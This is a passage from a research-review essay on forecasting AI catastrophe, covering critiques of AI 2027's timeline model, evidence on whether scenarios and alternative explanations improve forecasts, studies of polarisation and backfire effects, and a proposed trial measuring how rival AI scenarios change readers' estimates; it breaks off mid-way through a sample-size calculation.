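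That is a reasonable answer about sloths, but the problem remains. If a forecast hardly responds to AI's current ability, its date depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. titotal, the blogger who won $500 from the team for finding errors, made this case at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). titotal argued that the team had given little justification for the superexponential curve and that it matched the historical record poorly. Several other curves could fit the same few data points but predict very different dates.

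Lifland still thought progress might well speed up in this way. Part of the argument is that each doubling of task length may be easier than the last. A person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require learning to plan.

Later results support the team's view on speed. The task lengths that the British government cites imply a doubling roughly every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. METR had measured a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The trend clearly sped up, but two rates don't show whether it will keep accelerating or has settled at a new constant pace. The date still depends heavily on which it is.

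The host of AI Explained raised a different objection, that the model assumed nothing would interrupt the supply of money and computing power. If so, its forecast applied only to a world without the three shocks, and a reader who wanted an overall date had to adjust it for the chance of those shocks. He also thought 80% reliability was far too low a standard for systems working alone. A system that succeeds at each task 80% of the time, and can't check or retry its work, will complete ten tasks in a row about 11% of the time.

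### The case against a single number

Ruth still has good reason to publish her story alongside the "20%". Omar can't tell from the number alone whether she is worried about boards, thieves or wars, and trying to write a plausible sequence of events can expose a gap she had missed. Titotal and Johnson could challenge AI 2027's dates because the team had published the reasoning behind them.

Some analysts go further and argue that a single probability misleads people when they know very little. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, uses the example of a die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star and that up to four could. Lohn calls the 1/6 your Belief and the 4/6 the Plausibility. The gap between them comes from not knowing what is on the other three sides, and a single estimate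 of 1/3, based only on the sides you have seen, would leave it out.

Lohn suggests that people divide their judgement into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Ruth's 20% could mean 0.20, 0.80 and 0, if she claims to know the odds completely. It could also mean 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, if she has a little evidence, splits it one to four and admits she knows almost nothing else. Omar's 3% could mean 0.003, 0.097 and 0.90. In that case they would agree that a catastrophe is about 90% plausible and that the evidence for one is weak. They would then disagree mostly about how to guess where they lack evidence, and a search for cruxes among future events might miss that.

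This is a useful question to put to both of them, but a government can't work out from the three numbers how much to spend. A minister choosing between two programmes still needs a way to weigh outcomes, and will usually end up treating the ignorance as a probability. Lohn's argument also supports using a better set of numbers rather than stories, although Ruth could use a story to show which of her steps have evidence behind them.

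*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) makes a stronger case for stories, arguing that people round small probabilities down to zero. American officials did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons because they considered the plot highly unlikely. With "possibilistic" thinking, people avoid this mistake by asking what an event would do, whatever its odds. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, produced lessons that did not depend on how likely the attack was: hospitals could not take in a sudden wave of patients, and state and federal governments would clash.

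The same analysts note that about 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise encourages governments to keep weapons ready to launch immediately, which makes an accidental war more likely. Montgomery and Nelson also warn that frightening stories about AI can lead people to ignore probability altogether.

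One of their remedies is to keep scenarios close to existing technology and institutions. But in 2020, the assumptions they said to avoid included machine learning approaches that did not yet exist. Following that advice would have ruled out much of what AI companies have built since. A rule that excludes far-fetched stories can also exclude accurate ones, so it is safer to include an unlikely story and state its odds.

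Some evidence suggests that numerical forecasts can be informative even over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Both subjects change slowly, so the result offers only limited support for estimates of what AI will do by 2100.

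The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks of writing scenarios. They can create false confidence, provoke arguments over trivial details, and take busy policymakers much longer to read than a list of principles. The project considers the biggest risk to be "anchoring", or relying too heavily on one scenario, because even a writer's best guess may be unlikely. It therefore wants policies that would work in many futures, and writes scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. This helps with policy, but given Tetlock's results, it would be unwise to assume that more scenarios will also improve probability estimates.

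### Odds at each branch point

According to the project, it would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises AGI. Ruth can put the number in the margin instead. At each branch point, she lists the continuations she has thought of, adds "something else", and gives probabilities that total 100%. She prints the running product of the probabilities along the path beside them, so a reader at the tenth step can see that the path has an 11% chance. She puts her estimate of catastrophe on a separate line, because it also covers all the paths she hasn't written.

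The evidence for this comes from forecasting tournaments, not from readers of scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to receive scenario training, probability training or neither. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training encouraged people to imagine more futures, but it also taught them to draw decision trees and warned them against overpredicting change and letting probabilities add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

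Both courses improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. Scores ran from zero, which is perfect, to two, the worst. For people working alone, the average in the first week of a question was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the averages were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36. So imagining more futures doesn't have to damage forecasts if people also learn to keep their probabilities consistent, although the study can't show which part of the course helped. The questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, far less than any period in Ruth's story.

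Short courses of this kind seem to work reliably. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in tournaments over four years.

Ruth should also write "65%" rather than "probably". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to the few levels that phrases such as "likely" can distinguish, which consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result applies to questions that forecasters could practise on, so the second digit of Ruth's estimate may mean less.

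### Forecasts recorded before reading

Before Omar reads Ruth's scenario, he writes down how likely he thinks catastrophe and the scenario's main events are. Tetlock found that experts remembered their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, and that hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Without a record, Omar could move from 3% to 6% and believe he had always said about 5%.

Writing the number down won't stop the story from affecting him, but it lets him see how much his estimate has changed. If it has doubled, he should be able to name a fact or an argument that was new to him and say why it deserves that much weight. If he can't, he should go back to 3%. Ruth should write down her own estimate before she starts on the story, since she will spend far longer with it than he will.

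Going back to the first number can also be a mistake. Tetlock's hedgehogs did it, which protected them in these exercises, but in most of his research they changed their minds too little. Omar can decide what he learned claim by claim instead of adopting either habit as a general rule.

### Equal detail for each rival

Support theory suggests unpacking competing futures in equal detail. When Ruth unpacked only the catastrophe, her estimate of its probability rose from 20% to 27%. If she unpacks the good outcomes as thoroughly and their support also grows by half, from 80 to 120, her estimate returns to 30/150, or 20%.

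This is a prediction from a formula, and Tetlock's exercises suggest that it won't hold exactly. Imagining a story raised people's odds more when the story was about change than when things stayed the same, so giving both stories the same number of pages may still favour Ruth. Omar's future, in which hospitals take fifteen years to replace their record systems, is harder to make vivid than hers. Ruth and Omar can check for this by describing each outcome in one line to a few people who haven't read either story, asking them for odds, and comparing those with the readers' odds.

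The best-known pair of accounts fails this test badly, because only AI 2027 is a story. Ruth can reduce it to a page of claims instead of asking Narayanan and Kapoor to write a story. She can then put a page of claims from their essay beside it and give her odds for both before she opens either document.

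## Using alternative futures to reduce overconfidence

Describing rival futures in equal detail should help stop one vivid story from inflating a forecast. Many scenario planners think a second future can also reduce the overconfidence people had before they read any story. A forecaster is overconfident if, for example, only half of their 80% ranges contain the right answer.

Suppose a yearly survey finds that 12% of hospitals let AI software read routine scans without a doctor, up from 10% the year before. Omar is 80% sure that the figure for 2028 will be between 14% and 22%. He then writes a story in which hospitals adopt the software much faster than he expects. Afterwards he might widen his range, or change his opinion and move the whole range upwards. If the figure turned out to be 17%, neither change would have improved his forecast, so an experiment that measures only changes in people's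 ranges or opinions can't show that they became more accurate.

### How a second explanation works

People who can explain why something might happen tend to stop looking for other possibilities. Omar knows that hospitals are slow to change and that doctors will defend their jobs, so 22% seems like a safe upper limit. He also knows that insurers pay a great deal for missed tumours, but he hasn't thought about this because he could explain his forecast without it. To write the faster story, he has to ask who might push hospitals to change, and he remembers the insurers.

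Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to have this effect. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) argued that several biases arise because people neglect possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Its two experiments tested this on 150 people, one on judging new evidence about social issues and the other on testing impressions of someone's personality. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports that warning people about bias and telling them to be unbiased did not help, but telling them to consider alternatives did. Ruth could apply the technique to METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, by asking whether she would have trusted the same methods if they had shown no acceleration.

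Giving people a stronger motive may help when simply telling them to judge evidence evenly does not. Hirt and Markman cite a 1995 study in which people judged evidence evenly when they expected to have to justify their judgements to others and have them compared with experts' judgements.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts, too, were less influenced by a suggested number when they listed arguments against it. Omar could list arguments against the 20% that Ruth keeps repeating.

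### Any plausible alternative

In 1993 Hirt and Markman tested what kind of alternative works. They paid 115 baseball fans to read about the seven teams in one division. Some fans then explained how the Montreal Expos might have won it, and some of those went on to explain a win by another team. All the fans estimated the chance that the Expos would win:

| What the fans explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
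|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised the estimate by 23 points, and explaining a second plausible winner removed most or all of the increase. But explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team with almost no chance, had little effect. Hirt and Markman suggest that people who struggle to make an alternative believable may conclude that their first explanation was right. If Ruth asks Omar to imagine that every hospital has dismissed its doctors by 2028, he may not be any less sure of his 22%.

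The fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win as well as an Expos win ranked the Phillies about second in the division, while those who explained only an Expos win ranked them about third. Neither group was asked to explain a win by the Phillies, who were leading at the time and went on to win. This is good evidence that explaining a second outcome draws attention to possibilities beyond the ones a person has explained, but only weak evidence that it improves forecasting, because it comes from one division in one season.

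An alternative can reduce overconfidence without being the opposite of the first outcome. In another experiment, 548 students read about two fictional football teams. Explaining a narrow win and then a decisive win by the same team corrected their forecasts about as well as explaining a win by each team. This doesn't mean Ruth can safely write four versions of the same catastrophe, because the students made one overall judgement about the game, while Tetlock's experts estimated each story's probability separately and their totals came to well above 100%.

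These experiments also use "debiasing" in a limited sense, to mean undoing the effect of the first explanation. In one, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, then estimated the correlation between taking risks and succeeding in the job. Students who explained nothing gave an average of 0.32. Explaining a positive link raised this to 0.65, explaining a negative link lowered it to −0.17, and adding any second explanation brought it back to about 0.3. But the two case histories showed no link, so the second explanation only returned students to what they would have believed anyway. Likewise, if a second story brings Ruth back to her original 20%, that is no evidence that 20% is right.

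### When more alternatives make things worse

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) tested whether considering more alternatives helps more. Students read a description of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned who had won, listed ways the other side could have won, and then estimated how likely the real result would have seemed beforehand. People usually overestimate this once they know the result, an error called hindsight bias.

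In the second experiment, 79 students gave these averages:

| What the students did | Estimated chance of the result |
|---|---|
| Estimated without learning the result | 48% |
| Learned the result and listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned it and listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Learned it and tried to list ten | 68% |

The students who tried to list ten alternatives managed almost nine on average, but found it hard. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the war was unlikely to have ended any other way. Listing two alternatives was easier, but the fall from 58% to 54% was not statistically significant. There is clearer evidence that a long list can do harm.

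Two related studies support this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while thinking about alternatives also rated the known result as more likely, perhaps because this made the task feel hard. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have ended differently. Listing 12 made the bias worse, unless people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge.

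All of this research concerns events that had already happened, but the same reaction could easily affect forecasts. If Ruth asks Omar for ten ways that hospitals could adopt AI quickly and he gets stuck after six, he may become more confident in his 22% forecast, even though he has learned only that he doesn't know much about hospitals.

### Scenarios and confidence

Research on scenarios themselves gives conflicting results. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), business students forecast ranges for figures such as a company's profit margin or market share. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that the students gave wider ranges after using scenarios. But Schoemaker's study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges the second time even without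 scenarios.

Schoemaker thought scenarios work because people give a detailed story extra probability, which offsets their tendency to consider too few futures. That may be true, but the two errors may not be the same size, so Omar's upper limit could go from much too low to much too high.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked 186 people to forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Participants first read one scenario, two scenarios or, in the control group, none. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The number and type of scenarios also affected how uncertain people were, which Kuhn and Sniezek treated as separate from confidence. Ruth should therefore ask Omar for a range as well as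 how sure he feels, because the two can change differently.

### Scenarios and opinions

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts judging real decisions at one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments such as roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. They randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, while keeping the mix of employers similar across groups. Each group read its scenario, watched a video about it, discussed what it would mean for the region and voted on the investments. After lunch, everyone heard about all the scenarios.

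At a workshop for a port, experts' average confidence was 81.1% before the exercise and 81.4% after, although about 70% of individual judgements changed. After working with one scenario, experts tended to favour investments their group had found useful in that scenario and to turn against those the group had found wasteful. The experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful or wasteful, so some of this pattern may only show that people were consistent. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed about 37% of their judgements, roughly half the overall rate.

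At a workshop for a federal agency, 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and keeping their options open. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. This suggests people may start to plan for uncertainty even if they don't report feeling less sure.

None of the workshops had a control group, so some judgements might have changed after any day of discussion. It will also take decades to find out which investments were wise.

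### Scenarios and accuracy

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets. The students saw 20 weeks of past sales, which the researchers had generated at random around a constant average of 125 units. The best forecast for every product was 125, which made accuracy easier to measure. About two-thirds of the students also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product.

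Students without scenarios missed 125 by an average of 17 units, those with scenarios by about 24, and standard forecasting software by 11. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Nearly all the students, with or without scenarios, greatly underestimated how much demand varied.

The students seem to have paid attention only to the scenario that matched the latest sales figure. If sales had just risen above the average, they took the optimistic scenario as a reason to expect more of the same and discounted the pessimistic one. Montgomery and Nelson warn that policymakers, similarly, often fix on one scenario even when they have several. Yet the students who received scenarios rated their usefulness above four out of five. People's reports that a scenario exercise helped them are therefore poor evidence that it did.

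This experiment gave scenarios unusually little chance to help. The sales were random and the stories contained no information about them, so taking the stories seriously could only make students' forecasts worse. Omar's story about insurers, by contrast, might contain something true and important. The forecasts also covered one week, not several years. But for AI forecasters, a famous breakthrough is the equivalent of the latest sales figure. Someone who reads a fast scenario and a slow one in the week of the breakthrough may remember only the fast one.

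These experiments best support the claim that scenarios change opinions. The evidence that scenarios widen people's ranges is mixed, and the only experiment here that directly compared accuracy with and without scenarios found that they reduced it. Scenario training slightly improved forecasts in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues ran, but that training also taught forecasters to keep their probabilities consistent.

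### Choices for Ruth and Omar

One or two alternatives per forecast is a sensible limit, since longer lists can backfire. If Omar gets stuck, he should stop, and Ruth can remind him that an expert on hospitals might have found it easy to think of more. If they want a larger set of futures, they can divide the work among several people so that nobody has to produce ten.

He should then check that he finds the alternative plausible. If he would give it less than a 5% chance, he should look for a milder version. The 5% is a rule of thumb, but the baseball fans' response to the Marlins is a good reason to have some limit.

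Omar should also write the alternative himself. Goodwin and colleagues gave their students ready-made scenarios, but they cite research in which people who produced their own found them more plausible and became less overconfident. Hirt and Markman cite a study in which people who generated their own hypotheses considered more alternatives than people who judged someone else's list. These findings suggest that writing an alternative helps more than reading one, though they don't show that writing a long AI scenario would have the same effect. Ruth can correct Omar's draft afterwards, as Omar would correct Lena's.

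The timing of forecasts matters because each story affects how people read the next. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's forecasts for one scenario depended on whether they had also seen an opposing one. The opposing scenario should have made no difference, since it described a different world. So besides the range he recorded before writing, Omar should record what he would expect if the faster story came true, and then his overall range after considering both futures. Waiting a few days before the last step may not remove a story's influence, because Hirt and Markman cite a study in which the effect of explaining a theory lasted a week.

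### Scoring one range

In Omar's second story, an insurer finds that the software misses fewer tumours than doctors do and starts charging hospitals more if they don't use it. He keeps his lower limit at 14% but raises the upper one to 40%. To find out whether this was an improvement, he can use the interval score, which penalises a range for being wide and for missing the answer:

score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance from the range to the answer

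Here α is the probability that the forecaster assigns to the answer falling outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each percentage point of distance adds ten points to the score. The distance is zero if the answer falls inside the range, and lower scores are better.

| Share of hospitals in 2028 | Score for 14–22% | Score for 14–40% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 28 | 46 |
| 18% | 8 | 26 |
| 31% | 98 | 26 |
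| 45% | 238 | 76 |

The wider range does better only if the answer is above 23.8%. One result can't show whether the exercise helped, because an overconfident forecast sometimes does better than a sensible one by chance.

Suppose Omar does the same for 20 questions whose answers are all percentages. His first ranges are 10 points wide on average, and nine of them miss, by an average of 6 points. His average score is 10 + 10 × (9 × 6)/20 = 37. After he writes an alternative for each question, his ranges are 18 points wide on average and five miss, by an average of 4 points. His average score falls to 18 + 10 × (5 × 4)/20 = 28, so his forecasts have improved.

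Omar might have improved as much by thinking about each question again without writing a story. He can test this by choosing some questions at random and spending the same time on them that way. He could also have doubled the width of every range, which would have taken a minute. If that had left four misses averaging 5 points, his score would have been 20 + 10 × (4 × 5)/20 = 30, two points worse than the score he got after 20 afternoons of writing.

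## Checking whether readers moderate or harden their views

Omar can score his hospital forecasts in a few years, but Ruth can't wait until 2100 to learn how her story affected its readers. She can ask for their estimates before and after they read it. Suppose Ruth starts at 20% and Omar at 3%, or odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 32, and each reads the other's story. They might moderate their views and end at 15% and 4%, or harden them and end at 25% and 2%. Both estimates might also rise, to 27% and 4.5%. Omar would then have changed his mind, but Ruth's odds would still be about eight times his.

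### The death penalty study

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* that people with strong opinions accept supporting evidence at face value and look for faults in opposing evidence, which psychologists call biased assimilation. For their experiment, Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the experiment step by step.

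Every student read about two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. The students first saw each result on a card, then read about the method and what critics said of it. They rated each study and reported how their own views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8:

| Average answer | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
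| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Change in own support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Each side rated the study it agreed with more highly, and each said its views had become more extreme. The ratings are good evidence of biased assimilation, but the self-reports are weak evidence of hardening, because people may not know how much their views have changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation when they asked people to report their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, nobody who repeated the experiment and compared answers from before and after has found polarisation.

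The original experiment also had no comparison group, because everyone read the same mixture. When Guess and Coppock gave that mixture to 118 people online, they got similar ratings and even larger self-reported changes.

Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that mixed evidence only occasionally pushes people from a moderate view to an extreme one. They treated people who went from neutral to moderate as a separate group. A reader with no opinion about AI who finishes Ruth's story at 15% belongs in that group, because they had no view to harden.

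### Comparing people who read different things

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments that randomly assigned what each person read or watched. About 2,100 Americans took part in the one on gun control, shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, and about 1,400 of them saw evidence for or against stricter laws. In the other two, 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage and 686 read studies of the death penalty. They looked for backlash, where information moves one camp's average view away from the position it supports. Of 24 estimates, 23 were in the expected direction, though only 11 were statistically significant. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects some of the published numbers but leaves this conclusion unchanged. Because the estimates are averages, a few people may still have hardened their views.

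The death penalty experiment also shows how to tell a crux from a fact that people merely accept. Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two studies finding deterrence believed in it about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two studies against it. Support for the death penalty differed by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents. So deterrence seems closer to a crux for supporters, while most opponents probably object for other reasons. Part of the difference may come from the scale, which starts at 1. Opponents already averaged below 2, so evidence against deterrence could hardly lower their support.

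If the researchers had asked only about deterrence, both camps would have looked equally open to evidence, while asking only about the death penalty would have made opponents look stubborn. So Ruth needs to ask her readers about the events in her story as well as about catastrophe.

### Corrections, social media and group loyalty

Much of the fear that readers will harden their views comes from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students mock news articles, some of which corrected a politician's dubious claim. In two of their five experiments, the correction strengthened belief in the claim among the people most inclined to believe it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

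*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any of them. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved liberals' beliefs on 85% of the issues and conservatives' on 83%.

In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) now considers backfire effects extremely rare. He thinks false beliefs last because the effects of corrections fade and politicians keep repeating the claims. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the number had fallen back to its earlier level.

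One large experiment did find that some readers hardened their views. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who often used Twitter. A randomly chosen group was offered $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from the other political side, which participants weren't told when they received the offer. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale. The estimated effect was 0.60 points for the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the messages. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but not by a statistically significant amount.

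Experiments on Facebook have found either the opposite effect or none. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes an experiment in which two months of news from opposing outlets reduced people's hostility towards the other party. In another, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

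The studies' designs explain some of this. A correction is one message about one fact, and readers can accept it without giving up their politics. Bail's participants received about 720 messages in a month, many from politicians and campaigners, and the researchers measured their views on a range of policies. Bail and colleagues couldn't identify the cause but suggest resentment of elites may have played a part. The experiment that reduced hostility used news outlets instead and measured feelings about the other party, which can change while policy views stay the same.

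Group loyalty probably matters too. Cohen (2003), in *Party over policy*, argued that partisans judge a policy by how well it seems to fit their group's shared values. Holding an extreme view seems to matter less. In an adversarial collaboration that studied 6,181 Americans, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) found that people at the political extremes changed their beliefs in response to evidence only slightly less than others did.

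So Omar is unlikely to harden his views from reading Ruth's story once. Even the sceptics and concerned forecasters who argued for eight weeks in 2023 hardly moved apart, though they didn't converge either. A bigger danger is a year of posts that use her story to mock his side, especially if opinions about AI become part of people's politics.

AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue among the general public, according to Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. People who work on AI strategy see more division among themselves. In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to turn "polarized debates" into concrete plans. They start from two needs they think everyone shares: people must keep meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers must stay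 stable enough to arrange this.

### What a story adds

A story may persuade people differently than arguments such as corrections and studies do. Psychologists call immersion in a story "transportation". An immersed reader argues back less, and the events can come to feel a little like personal experience.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested unusually personal stories. In their first experiment, people spent about six minutes with an AI system writing a story about their own lives in which cuts to science funding had delayed a specialist's appointment by 14 months. The second experiment was about a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated.

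Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. But the effect on policy views was 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. People who already knew something about science funding hardly changed their policy views. The researchers also changed their questions between the two experiments, so the subject may not explain the whole difference. Transportation, or absorption in the story, explained little by itself. Most of the measured indirect effect on policy views came through how relevant people found the issue to their own lives.

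*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing rival scenarios. American parents read about two versions of 2050, one with strong climate policy and one without. Some read a plain report, some letters from a stranger in each future, and some letters from their own child as an adult. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. They also made the good future seem less likely, although all the groups learned about the same two futures.

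The researchers analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures. That left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups, so more people may have skipped a letter than a report, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested. Still, Ruth should not assume that a reader who responds emotionally has changed their estimate, and she should check how her story affects the odds readers give Omar's.

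### Messages about AI risk

Some critics of AI safety worry that stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. People who read five headlines about AI threatening humanity rated AI as more capable of threatening humanity, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. In one experiment they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result did not appear in a larger experiment.

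Changing only the predicted date may affect readers' views even less. In a March 2024 survey, Anil Menon and a co-author named Zhang told some people that AI able to threaten jobs would arrive soon, and others that it would arrive much later. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those told to expect it soon were not significantly more alarmed.

An informal poll shows that the format can change the result. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempower humanity, read one argument for worrying, and estimated again. In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Without the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. One argument was a decoy about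 AI helping to produce music, and people rated it the third most compelling. People also changed their answers more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 produced larger changes. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched before-and-after answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. Respondents were asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

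| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average estimate rose from about 50% to 57%, and confidence rose as well. Before the talk, the groups had given similar estimates, but afterwards the people who knew least about the subject tended to give the highest. An hour of discussion may therefore have created disagreement in the audience.

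This is weak evidence about camps. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the expert row depends on two people who lowered their estimates. Some of the others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker and the moderator wrote it. Still, newcomers also moved most in Ashkinaze's science experiment, so Omar may not react to a story as a newcomer would.

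No published experiment seems to have given readers AI 2027, or any pair of rival AI scenarios, and compared their forecasts with those of people who read neither. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes the nearest study, a pilot with 42 members of a LessWrong chat group. About half of them first imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself. They had to decide whether to order a military strike, and 38% said yes. This group then rated four kinds of US-China cooperation 5 to 9 percentage points more likely than the others did. The frightening story may have made people think that governments would act to prevent such a conflict, but with so few participants the result could easily be chance.

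A larger experiment on competing accounts of technology may report soon. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan to show each of 1,500 participants a video about technology replacing workers, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated topic. They had posted no results when they registered the plan. No participant watches both accounts of technology, so the experiment can't show what happens when a reader has to compare them.

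### A trial with both stories

The trial proposed earlier for pairs of forecasters would test whether writing stories helps opponents find better questions. Ruth and Omar would need a different one to learn what finished stories do to readers:

1. They recruit people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 below 5% or above 15%, and record how much each person already knows about the arguments.
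2. Within each camp, chance decides whether a person reads Ruth's story, Omar's, both or neither. Everyone reads two texts of 3,000 words in random order, with articles on an unrelated subject taking the place of any missing story.
3. Before and after reading, everyone estimates the chance of catastrophe and of the main events in both stories, always in the same answer format. They also say how confident they are and how reasonable they think the other camp is.
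4. Each reader names the checkable claim that they think accounts for most of the disagreement, and estimates the chance of catastrophe if it is true and if it is false.
5. Someone from the other camp, who has read neither story and doesn't know what the writer read, answers the same two questions about that claim. The opponent confirms it as a crux if learning the answer would at least double or halve both people's odds.
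6. Everyone gives new estimates a month later, in case the effects fade.

Ruth and Omar need a group that reads neither story. They choose people for their extreme answers, and some of those answers will be unusually extreme by chance. The people who gave them will tend to give milder answers the next time, so the camps would seem to move closer together even if nobody read anything about AI.

The main question is whether reading both stories narrows the gap between the camps more than reading neither does. The number of people needed in each group, within each camp, is:

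n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² × (1 − R²) / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 4 is there because the comparison uses four averages, one for each of the two groups in each camp. The other three numbers are assumptions:

- d is the smallest change in the gap worth detecting. Ruth and Omar measure it in doublings of the odds. Their own gap is about three doublings, and they decide that half a doubling is worth knowing about, so d = 0.5.
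- s is the standard deviation of the estimates within a camp, which they guess is two doublings.
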